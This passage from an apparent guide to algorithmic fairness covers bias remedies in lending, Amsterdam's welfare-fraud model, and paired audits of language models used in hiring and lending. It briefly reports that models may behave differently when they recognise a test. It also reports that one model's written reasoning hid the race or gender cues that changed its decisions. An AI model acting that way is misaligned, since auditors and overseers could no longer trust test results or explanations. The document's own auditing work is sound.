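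The five failures among the large gaps came from how the study applied and measured the remedy. Four involved tiny groups. The COMPAS test data, for example, included one Native American defendant, so that group's rate could only be 0% or 100%. When the study left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap shrank in all four cases.

The fifth failure involved a random forest, a type of model that can almost memorise its training records. The thresholds had been chosen on those same records, as in Fairlearn's documented examples, and on new students the gap rose from 24 points to 36. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the gap fell to less than 1 point. Cruz and Hardt had used separate records and large groups, which may explain why they had neither problem.

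Results can also depend on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. In the same study, identical runs gave different results even after the seed of every model was fixed, because Fairlearn's threshold method makes its own random choices and needs its own seed. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six speech models that differed only in their training seed varied in how unequally they served different groups. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the confidence interval from a single run.

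A remedy can give stable results and still fail to reduce a disparity. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran a remedy for a vendor's student early-warning system with 20 seeds, and the results barely varied. When the remedy targeted gender, it changed no predictions in any run, and the false positive rates remained 56% for women and 41% for men. An engineer should therefore repeat the training several times and report both the average gap and how much it varies between runs.

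The make-up of the test data also affects how well a remedy appears to work. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that remedies based on language models did worse than older methods. Earlier studies had reported promising results, partly because they used artificially balanced test sets, which make gaps look smaller. When the researchers switched to data with the natural mix of people, the measured gap in selection rates rose by 138% on average.

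A method that works for one fairness goal may do little for another. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, compared three ways of weighting training records on eleven datasets: equal weights, the standard reweighing formula, and weights from a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of weights and recombines the best. When the goal was equal selection rates, the genetic algorithm did best on more datasets than either alternative. Its advantage was smaller for false negative rates. The comparison may overstate this advantage, because the researchers picked the algorithm's best results using the test data, and it had many more attempts than the formula.

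Fairlearn's developers tested the toolkit on more than 300,000 loan applications, 8% of which ended in default (Dudík, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit*). Their model did not use sex, but it produced a gap of 8 percentage points between men and women in adverse events, meaning wrongful refusals and loans that went bad. Fairlearn's remedies cut the gap to 1 point with no statistically significant effect on the lender's costs.

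This is good evidence that a large gap can be closed with little downside, but it comes from one dataset, and a downside too small to detect may still exist. The data also include only applications with a repayment outcome, so the result may not hold for the kind of people the lender's earlier rules turned away.

### When a remedy may use group membership

In the United States, a lender generally can't set separate thresholds by race or sex, because that would be disparate treatment under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Dudík and colleagues note a narrow exception in the CFPB's rules for thresholds that depend on age. The Act also allows special-purpose credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, though the CFPB has moved to stop for-profit lenders from basing them on race, colour, national origin or sex. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly bans employers from using different cut-off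 scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The law is less clear about remedies that use group data only to build the model, such as reweighing. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, which an employer can justify only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But it also said that an employer may consider how to design a test to be fair to everyone before giving it.

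Supporters of group-aware training compare it to designing an exam. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that considering race while building a model is not automatically disparate treatment, since many corrections don't make anyone's result depend on their own race. The opposing view is that choosing training weights to change the racial make-up of the results is itself a decision made because of race. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the EEOC guidelines applied similar reasoning to employers. Lenders are also in a weaker position since the CFPB dropped its effects test, because they can no longer easily say they changed a model to avoid a disparate-impact claim.

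A search for a less discriminatory model is easier to defend than either remedy, because the lender can limit its use of group data to comparing finished models. Someone could still object that the lender chose a model because of its results by race.

European Union law also forbids direct discrimination by race, ethnic origin or sex in services such as credit. It does not cover age in lending, though national laws may. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. EU countries may allow "positive action" to make up for a group's disadvantages, but in employment cases the court has rejected automatic preferences. It has accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men where women are under-represented, provided the employer also considers each candidate individually. A fixed lower threshold for one group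 looks more like the automatic preferences the court has rejected.

The legal status of reweighing is less certain. It can be seen as positive action, which needs a legal basis, or as the correction of a faulty measurement, which favours nobody. Data protection law also makes reweighing more practical than separate thresholds, which would require asking every new applicant for their ethnic origin. Needing such data indefinitely is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete it under Article 4a of the AI Act.

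### Who loses when the gap shrinks

A gap can shrink without anyone being better off. Our lender could pass the four-fifths rule just by refusing 20 more people in group A. If those people were typical of the group's approved applicants, about 17 of them would have repaid. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for making groups equal by harming the better-off one.

Levelling down is common in image recognition. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared a plain model with 13 other training methods on photographs of celebrities. Ten of the 13 produced a larger accuracy gap between groups than the plain model. The method with the smallest gap cut it from 6.8 points to 5.9, but accuracy fell from 90.5% to 89.1% for the better-served group and from 83.8% to 83.2% for the other.

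On tabular data, remedies usually shift selections from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight remedies to 32 tasks, such as predicting credit risk, and ran each 20 times. The remedies raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate in 64% of cases and lowered the advantaged group's in 52%. Reweighing, for example, raised the average selection rate of disadvantaged groups from 35% to 38% and lowered that of advantaged groups from 49% to 45%. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate also rose in 61% of cases, which for a lender would mean more loans to people who can't repay them.

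Chen and colleagues then applied the best remedy only to the disadvantaged group. That group benefited without any loss to the other, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the remedy to everyone. But this approach uses a different model for each group, which raises the same legal problem as separate thresholds.

A remedy can also close a gap by treating everyone worse, and the ratio between groups won't reveal this on its own. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a model of consumer loans predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After post-processing, the ratio was almost exactly 1 because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group. It had previously predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers, and 20% actually defaulted. Part of the increase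 came from a change in what the thresholds were meant to maximise, rather than from the fairness constraint.

**New gaps in subgroups** are harder to notice. Suppose our group B has 100 women and 100 men, and the lender approves 48 of each. A remedy adds 20 approvals in group B, but 19 go to men because it relies on a feature that is common among men, such as a trade licence. Group B's approval rate rises to 58% and its impact ratio to 0.94, but the lender now approves 67% of the men and 49% of the women.

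A remedy can also affect the people the model still refuses. Two groups can have equal approval rates even if refused applicants in one group must pay off $1,000 of debt to qualify and those in the other must pay off $5,000. Researchers call the ability to reverse a decision recourse. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) measured recourse on five datasets, four of them about credit. For each refused person, they searched for a small change to the record that would lead to approval, then compared the size of that change between groups.

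Reweighing often brought approval rates closer together, but it widened the average gap in the size of the change from 0.008 to 0.012, a small increase on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference between two records. Cavus and Yardimci instead recommend preferential resampling, which duplicates or removes records close to the decision boundary, but the evidence for it is mixed. The improvements they highlight, in the number of features a person must change and in how far past the threshold the change takes them, were not statistically significant. On income data, resampling also overcorrected, leaving women with a true positive rate 1.6 to 1.8 times that of men.

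Before adopting a remedy, the lender should compare each group's approval and error rates with and without it, including in the larger subgroups, and look at what refused applicants would have to change to be approved.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam followed most of the usual advice on fairness and still had to abandon its model. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

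The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and had the city run tests on its confidential data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the results. The people involved give their accounts in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

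The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The training data had two weaknesses. The labels reflected staff judgments, which the city admitted were partly subjective, and more than half of the cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

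A council of welfare recipients and advocates objected from the start. The city dropped some features, including age, in response to the council's comments, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of each group. These are the figures for its first model:

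| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The city chose its measure to spread needless investigations evenly, but the measure depends on the share of each group that needed no investigation. In this data, that share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. The gap between the groups is 4 points by the city's measure and 18 points among people who needed no investigation. By the measure in the last row, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants.

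In 2022 the city ran the model on a year of past applications and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. It also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model. The bias changed direction more than once:

| Stage | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
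| First model | Non-Dutch nationals (by 30%), people of non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) and men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Men and full-time parents, with little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals and women (by 22%) |

To correct the first model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among cases that had not, it did the opposite. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap in how often a flag was wrong. Lighthouse Reports overstates this second trade-off by calling it mathematically guaranteed. When base rates differ between groups, the measures can't all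 be equal, but a particular correction doesn't have to make one of them worse.

The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which most cases were suspicious, so its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold.

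The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 11% of women and 9% of men, women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the difference would not be statistically significant at the 5% level (z = 1.3). The pilot's applicants may also have differed from those in the tests. Lighthouse Reports also warns that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

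The sources disagree about how the pilot worked. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the first human screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application as well. According to the city's description in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, staff checked every flagged application before a full investigation. That page lists the model as out of use. Its latest version, from September 2025, still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, although the pilot results had contradicted that claim two years earlier.

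In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Those involved drew different lessons. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year to improve the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project was wrong in principle, because it used past behaviour to judge what people would do. He had also warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, said the technical safeguards had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified.

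Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the model meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. The pilot exposed the problem before the city adopted the model permanently, but it didn't establish that caseworkers are fairer.

### Checking a model after release

Our lender needs to repeat its checks after release, and a single monthly limit can miss a persistent problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* proposes a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up small excesses over time. With the paper's settings, the monitor adds any part of the gap in selection rates above 11 points to a running total and raises an alert when the total passes 10. If the lender's gap stays at 14 points, the total grows by 3 a month and the alert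 comes in the fourth month. A rule that reacts only to gaps above 15 points would never raise an alert. The study tested the monitor only on simulated changes, so we don't know how many false alarms it would cause in practice.

**Late outcomes** make error rates harder to monitor than approval rates. The lender knows its approval rates at once, but a borrower may take years to default. Suppose 13% of group A's loans and 25% of group B's eventually default. The lender then lends more to group B, so half of that group's loans are new, and only 5% of those have defaulted so far. Group B's overall default rate is now 15%, which looks close to group A's. Comparing loans of the same age avoids this mistake.

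**Staff overrides** can undo a remedy even if the model doesn't change. If loan officers approve 10 people in group A whom the model refused and refuse 6 people in group B whom it approved, the impact ratio falls from 0.77 to 0.71. The lender should record every override and the officer's reason.

**A new threshold** should also trigger a new check. Suppose the lender expects a recession and raises its threshold, which excludes 60 more people in group A and 24 more in group B. The approval rates fall to 56% and 36%, and their ratio falls to 0.64. Group B loses a larger share of its approvals because a larger share of its approved applicants were close to the old threshold. The person who makes this change may work in finance and never see the fairness report.

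Lending decisions also affect borrowers' future credit scores. Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled lending in which borrowers' scores rise when they repay and fall when they default. They found that requiring equal selection rates or equal opportunity could raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how likely the additional borrowers are to repay.

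To see how this can happen in our example, suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. At present, 72 of group B's borrowers repay and 24 default, so the average score across all 200 applicants in the group rises by 9 points. If the lender made the 124 loans needed to match group A's approval rate, at least 44 would default, and the group's average score would fall by at least 3 points. The next time they applied, members of group B would on average look riskier than before the remedy.

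## Pipelines built on language models

Our lender's credit model turns a table of numbers into a score. Suppose the lender also wants to consider the letters that some refused applicants send to explain, for example, a missed payment. It gives each letter to a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions, and asks whether a loan officer should reconsider the case. Employers use language models to screen CVs, and other companies use them to summarise cases or answer customers.

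This makes fairness harder to test. Nobody has recorded which letters deserved a second look, so the lender can't calculate error rates. If the model answers only yes or no, the lender has no threshold to adjust. The same letter can get different answers in different runs, because the software usually generates text partly at random. The lender also didn't train the model, can't inspect its training data, and may have to switch versions when the developer releases a new one.

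The system also includes the prompt (the instructions and data the lender sends to the model), and rewording it can change who gets a second look. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) therefore treats readiness for use as a property of the whole set-up, including the prompt, the screening rules and the form of the answer, not just the language model.

### A paired test with repeated runs

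The most common test is an audit study of the model, using inputs that differ in one detail. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an audit study of human employers, with more than 83,000 job applications, distinctively Black names lowered employers' contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

The lender could run the test like this:

1. Take 500 real letters and remove the names.
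2. Make two versions of each letter, one with a name common in group A and one with a name common in group B. Use many different names, because a single name may also suggest someone's age or social class.
3. Send each version to the model separately, with the prompt and settings that the lender uses for real applicants.
4. Count the pairs in which the two versions get different answers.

Suppose these are the results:

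| | B version: reconsider | B version: don't reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| A version: reconsider | 280 | 40 |
| A version: don't reconsider | 20 | 160 |

The model recommends a second look for 320 of the A versions (64%) and 300 of the B versions (60%). The gap comes entirely from the 60 pairs with different answers. If the group made no difference, about 30 of them would favour each group, but 40 favour A. McNemar's test, which Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, use for such pairs, gives

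(|40 − 20| − 1)² / (40 + 20) = 6.0.

A test statistic above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. The ordinary z-test for two rates would give only 1.3, because it does not account for the pairing and treats the differences between letters as noise.

Some of the 60 changes may have nothing to do with the name. The lender sends the A version of every letter again to see how many answers change by chance. Suppose 50 of the 500 do. Most of the original 60 changes could then be random, but random changes should favour each group about equally often, and the original 60 did not.

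The lender can measure the gap more precisely by sending each version five times. If a letter gets a yes in four runs with the A name and two runs with the B name, its difference is 40 points. Suppose the differences average 3.2 points across the 500 letters, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% interval is 3.2 ± 1.96 × 20 / √500, or 1.4 to 5.0 points. The formula uses 500, the number of letters, because repeated answers about the same letter aren't independent.

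A paired test measures only the effect of the detail that changes. If people in group B tend to write less formally and the model favours formal letters, the test won't reveal the resulting disadvantage, because both versions of a letter have the same style. The lender still needs to compare how often real applicants from each group get a second look.

### Experiments on hiring and lending

Recent experiments differ on which groups language models favour, and some show no clear effect. Besides those in the three papers above, the main experiments are in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026).

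| Study | Models | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14, released from 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 pairs of candidates per model, with Black or white names | The only 2023 model favoured white names by 2.1 points; nine of the 13 later ones favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 | 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions | Salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men |
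| Tan and colleagues | 18 | 4,100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore | Résumés suggesting Chinese or white men generally did best |
| Karvonen and Marks | Several from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral | Real résumés with altered names | Gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 | 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage | None of 36 planned comparisons significant after correction |
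| Roy and colleagues | 4 | 210 résumés for 14 jobs | Little or no effect of names |

**The choice of model** explains some of the disagreement. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, also favoured men, but ten of the 12 later models they tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. They suggest that developers' changes to training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from the older generation.

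The results also depend on what the model is asked. Gao and colleagues asked whether to call a candidate, and Keita and colleagues asked for a salary estimate. A model could favour women for interviews and still suggest paying them less. The résumés in the salary experiment also used different adjectives for men and women, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues therefore tested 300 résumés with the same adjectives in the male and female versions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

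**The answer format** can create a gap in selection rates by itself. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), seven of nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons between two résumés when the prompt allowed ties. When they had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the first résumé. The ratio of selection rates then fell to 0.39, but this apparently severe adverse impact disappeared when ties were allowed. Vohra and Ravikiran found that coming first helped a candidate as much as any demographic trait they measured. A lender that compares applicants in pairs should therefore allow ties and run every pair in both orders.

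Vohra and Ravikiran's result is only partly reassuring for lenders. When models rated loan applicants one at a time, the data ruled out a bias as large as earlier research had reported. When models ranked applicants, the test wasn't sensitive enough to rule out a bias that large. The models also nearly always identified a transparent test as a test, so they may behave differently with real applicants.

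Adding realistic details to a prompt can bring back a gap that a simple test misses. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate. With a short, generic prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was less than 2 percentage points in four open-weight models. When they added an employer's name, location and description of its culture, taken from Meta's public careers page, one model's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

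Asking commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. These interactions are hard to predict, so a test with a simplified prompt can't replace a test with the real one.

The wording of a job advert can also affect how a model scores candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "dominant" lowered the scores of female candidates, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of candidates who weren't white. However, the prompts stated each candidate's gender or race, and the researchers identified this label, which an employer can leave out,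 as the main cause.

### Scoring free text

Summaries and replies to customers need an extra step, because the lender has to turn the text into scores it can compare. Suppose two customers with different names ask the lender's chatbot the same question about a missed payment. A second language model, called a judge, can score each reply on whether it mentions the right to appeal and how encouraging it is. The lender should first remove names from the replies so that they can't affect the scores. It should also have the judge score some replies twice and compare a sample of its scores with staff scores, because the judge can be biased or inconsistent too.

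*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to nearly a million résumé summaries from four models. Each résumé appeared under eight names that suggested different combinations of race and gender. Every summary had three factual sentences and one that assessed the candidate's fit for the job. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the assessment sometimes did.

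When two judge models scored only the assessments from one of the summarising models, differences between groups were negligible, but the same résumé often got different scores under different names. On a scale of 1 to 10, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 2 points for 14% of résumés with one judge and 21% with the other. When the judges scored the original résumés instead, the figures were 5% and 8%. Comparing group averages would not reveal this problem because it affects candidates from every group.

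Much of the variation was random. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name sharply changed the tone of the assessment, rerunning the model with the same name also did. An employer can therefore find most of the unstable cases by rerunning the model, and have a person review them, without knowing anyone's race or gender. The study used invented résumés and no human recruiters, so it can't show how often such changes would alter a real hiring decision.

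### BBQ and developers' system cards

Developers can't test every use of a general model, so they often use standard sets of questions. One of the best known is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from BBQ in which two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair. The question is who was unable to understand the discussion, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Other BBQ questions include the necessary information, to check whether the model follows a stereotype instead of the stated facts.

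Accuracy alone can hide a bias. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions that don't give enough information to choose an answer. It could get 950 right, an accuracy of 95%, while 40 of its 50 mistakes match a stereotype. A model that always answered "not enough information" would get all of these questions right and every question with enough information wrong. A BBQ result should therefore include separate figures for the two kinds of question and show whether the errors tend to match stereotypes.

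A developer may publish a BBQ score in a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. A poor score is a reason to test the model more thoroughly or choose another. A good score shows that the model avoids certain stereotypes in multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't estimate the gap in a lender's decisions. In the work by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 on BBQ and another popular bias test, yet it was one of the models that developed a racial gap when Karvonen and Marks added details about Meta.

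Before relying on a system card, the lender should check that the card covers the exact version of the model it will use and find out how the developer counted refusals to answer. The lender then needs to run a paired test with its own prompt and letters.

### When the right answer depends on the group

BBQ and most similar tests reward a model for treating groups alike. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 such tests and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They argue that ignoring these differences is sometimes a mistake. For example, US employment law may require a shop that bans headwear to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

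They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, the right answer depends on the group in half of the questions and not in the other half. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness asks how often the model is right to make a distinction:

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was justified).

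If a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly does so in 200 questions that don't, its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000, or 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 / 800, or 0.75.

Of the ten models tested, the two with the best results on ordinary bias tests rarely scored above 0.75 on either difference awareness or contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could change its answer to say that neither sex was.

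Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think models can recognize when treating groups differently is justified (difference awareness) but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models decide whether a situation justified different treatment before answering the question. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But correcting a model's first decision didn't always improve its final answer.

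The dispute is partly about values. The question of what the law says on headwear has a reasonably objective answer, but the question of whether employers should try harder to recruit Black management analysts does not. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject the values behind four of their eight sets, and advise against averaging the results. Zhang and colleagues used only those four, so a higher score in their experiment partly reflects closer agreement with the values behind the questions.

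A lender may need both kinds of test. An applicant's name shouldn't affect whether a letter gets a second look. But if customers ask the chatbot whether US lenders may ever consider age or race in a credit decision, it should answer differently for each, because the rules contain a narrow exception for age.

### Remedies

**Instructions in the prompt** are easy to add but unreliable. Karvonen and Marks tried four warnings against discrimination, and gaps still appeared. Asking models to explain their choices doesn't solve the problem either. When Tan and colleagues did this, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups in head-to-head comparisons rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points, although some models improved.

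A model's written explanations are also poor evidence of how it decided. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written reasoning mentioned neither trait in any of these cases.

Hiding applicants' names leaves many clues to their ethnicity and gender. Tan and colleagues removed names but kept languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering. One model scored 0.97 out of 1 at identifying ethnicity, but 0.13 when these details were also removed. Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped to reveal gender. Deleting all such details would remove some that are relevant to the job.

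Conventional models have the same problem. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) replaced the values of known proxies in tabular data with those of the advantaged group, then corrected the decisions that changed. The impact ratio improved but still fell short of the four-fifths rule, because the remaining features were also partly proxies.

**Editing internal representations** worked better in the experiments by Karvonen and Marks. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for text about Black and white people to find a direction, u, that separates them, and did the same for gender. They then changed each list of activations, v, to

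v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

where v · u is the position of v along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If text about white people averages 4 on this scale and text about Black people averages 2, the edit moves everything to 3. The rest of v stays the same.

The edit usually reduced the gap to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5, even when the only clue to race was a college. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a lender that accesses a model only through the developer's online service can't use it. The tests compared only Black candidates with white candidates, and men with women.

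**Fine-tuning** means training a language model further on the lender's own examples. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* compared this and other uses of language models with conventional remedies on tabular data. It tested eight conventional remedies against eight prompt-based methods, most of which included 16 labelled examples. On 30,000 credit records with sex as the protected trait, the conventional remedies averaged 81% accuracy and a gap of 1.2 points between the sexes in favourable predictions. The prompt-based methods averaged 67% and 3.7 points. About 78% of the customers in these records didn't default, so predicting that nobody would default would have been more accurate than the prompt-based methods were on average.

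Those figures come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but four stronger models, including GPT-5, also did worse than the conventional remedies on income data. Fine-tuning on all the training data helped considerably but brought no significant gain in fairness over the conventional methods. A lender whose data is already in a table therefore has little reason to replace its credit model with a language model. The comparison doesn't cover letters or CVs, which conventional models can't easily process.

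The lender needs to **test the whole pipeline** whichever remedy it chooses, because staff may follow a biased recommendation. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that favoured certain races. The participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. As with the credit model, the lender should measure the gap in the final decisions too. It should repeat the paired test whenever the prompt or the model changes.

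The lender can also limit what the language model does. Nghiem and colleagues found that names affected assessments much more than they affected facts, and suggest separating the two. The model could extract the date and cause of a missed payment from each letter, and a fixed rule could decide which cases go to a loan officer. Staff could check the extracted facts against the letters, and the lender would again have a rule it can inspect and adjust.

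## Documenting the data, the model and the checks

Regulators, customers and future engineers can make little use of a test result unless someone has recorded what the test covered. Several standard documents serve this purpose, and they differ mainly in whether they describe a dataset, a model or a finished product.

| Document | Question it answers | Main contents | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
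| Datasheet | Where did this dataset come from, and what is it fit for? | Motive, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, maintenance | The dataset's creators |
| Model card | What is this model for, and how well does it work for different groups? | Intended use, data, metrics, results by group, ethical considerations, caveats | The model's developer |
| FactSheet | Can a customer trust this AI service? | Purpose, performance, safety, security, origins | The service's supplier |
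| System card | What can this general model do, and what risks did its developer find? | Abilities, risks, test results | The model's developer |
| Technical documentation under the EU AI Act | Does this high-risk system comply with the law? | Design, data, tests, human oversight, risk management, monitoring | The system's provider |

### From voluntary proposals to a legal duty

The first three documents date from 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Several of the questions in a datasheet concern fairness, such as whether the data is a representative sample, which groups it identifies, and whether people described themselves or someone else inferred the information. Creators should read the questions before they collect any data, while they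 can still change their plans. A lender that has to explain its labels at this stage may notice that "ever 30 days late" is a poor stand-in for default.

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes Google's later version, a short, structured summary that includes the reasons behind decisions about the data.

IBM's *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposes documenting the finished service, which may combine several models, because a service can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Arnold and colleagues modelled the document on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer assures customers in writing that a product meets a standard. Suppliers would do their own testing, and publication would be voluntary at first. Because a supplier could choose metrics and test conditions that make its service look better, Arnold and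 colleagues wanted the industry to standardise both.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page document with nine sections. The card should explain the choice of metrics and decision threshold, give confidence intervals, and break results down by single traits and by combinations of traits. The paper cites a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which hired only white women as secretaries and only Black men for factory jobs. Looking at race or sex alone hid the exclusion of Black women from both kinds of job.

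"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a smile detector that breaks down errors by age and gender. When the detector reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card also lists what the test left out, including race and skin type.

In the amended text published by the European Commission, *Article 11* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation before a system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, including the metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts", the system's accuracy for specific groups, the labelling procedures and any trade-offs the provider made. The people responsible must date and sign all test reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The annex doesn't set a maximum gap between groups,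 so a system with a large gap can still have complete documentation.

### A bad fairness entry and a good one

Suppose our lender's model card contains this entry:

> Fairness: tested for bias; passed.

If a lender says only that it tested its model for fairness, nobody could show that the claim is false. The lender might have compared men with women on last year's data, or looked at one metric out of ten. A reader can't tell which groups, people or model version the test covered, or what result would have counted as a failure.

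A useful entry for the same model might look like this. The counts come from the earlier sections, and the dates and a few other details are invented here.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and use | Version 3.1, for personal loans of up to 12 months |
| Data | Everyone who reached the credit check from January 1 to March 31, 2025 |
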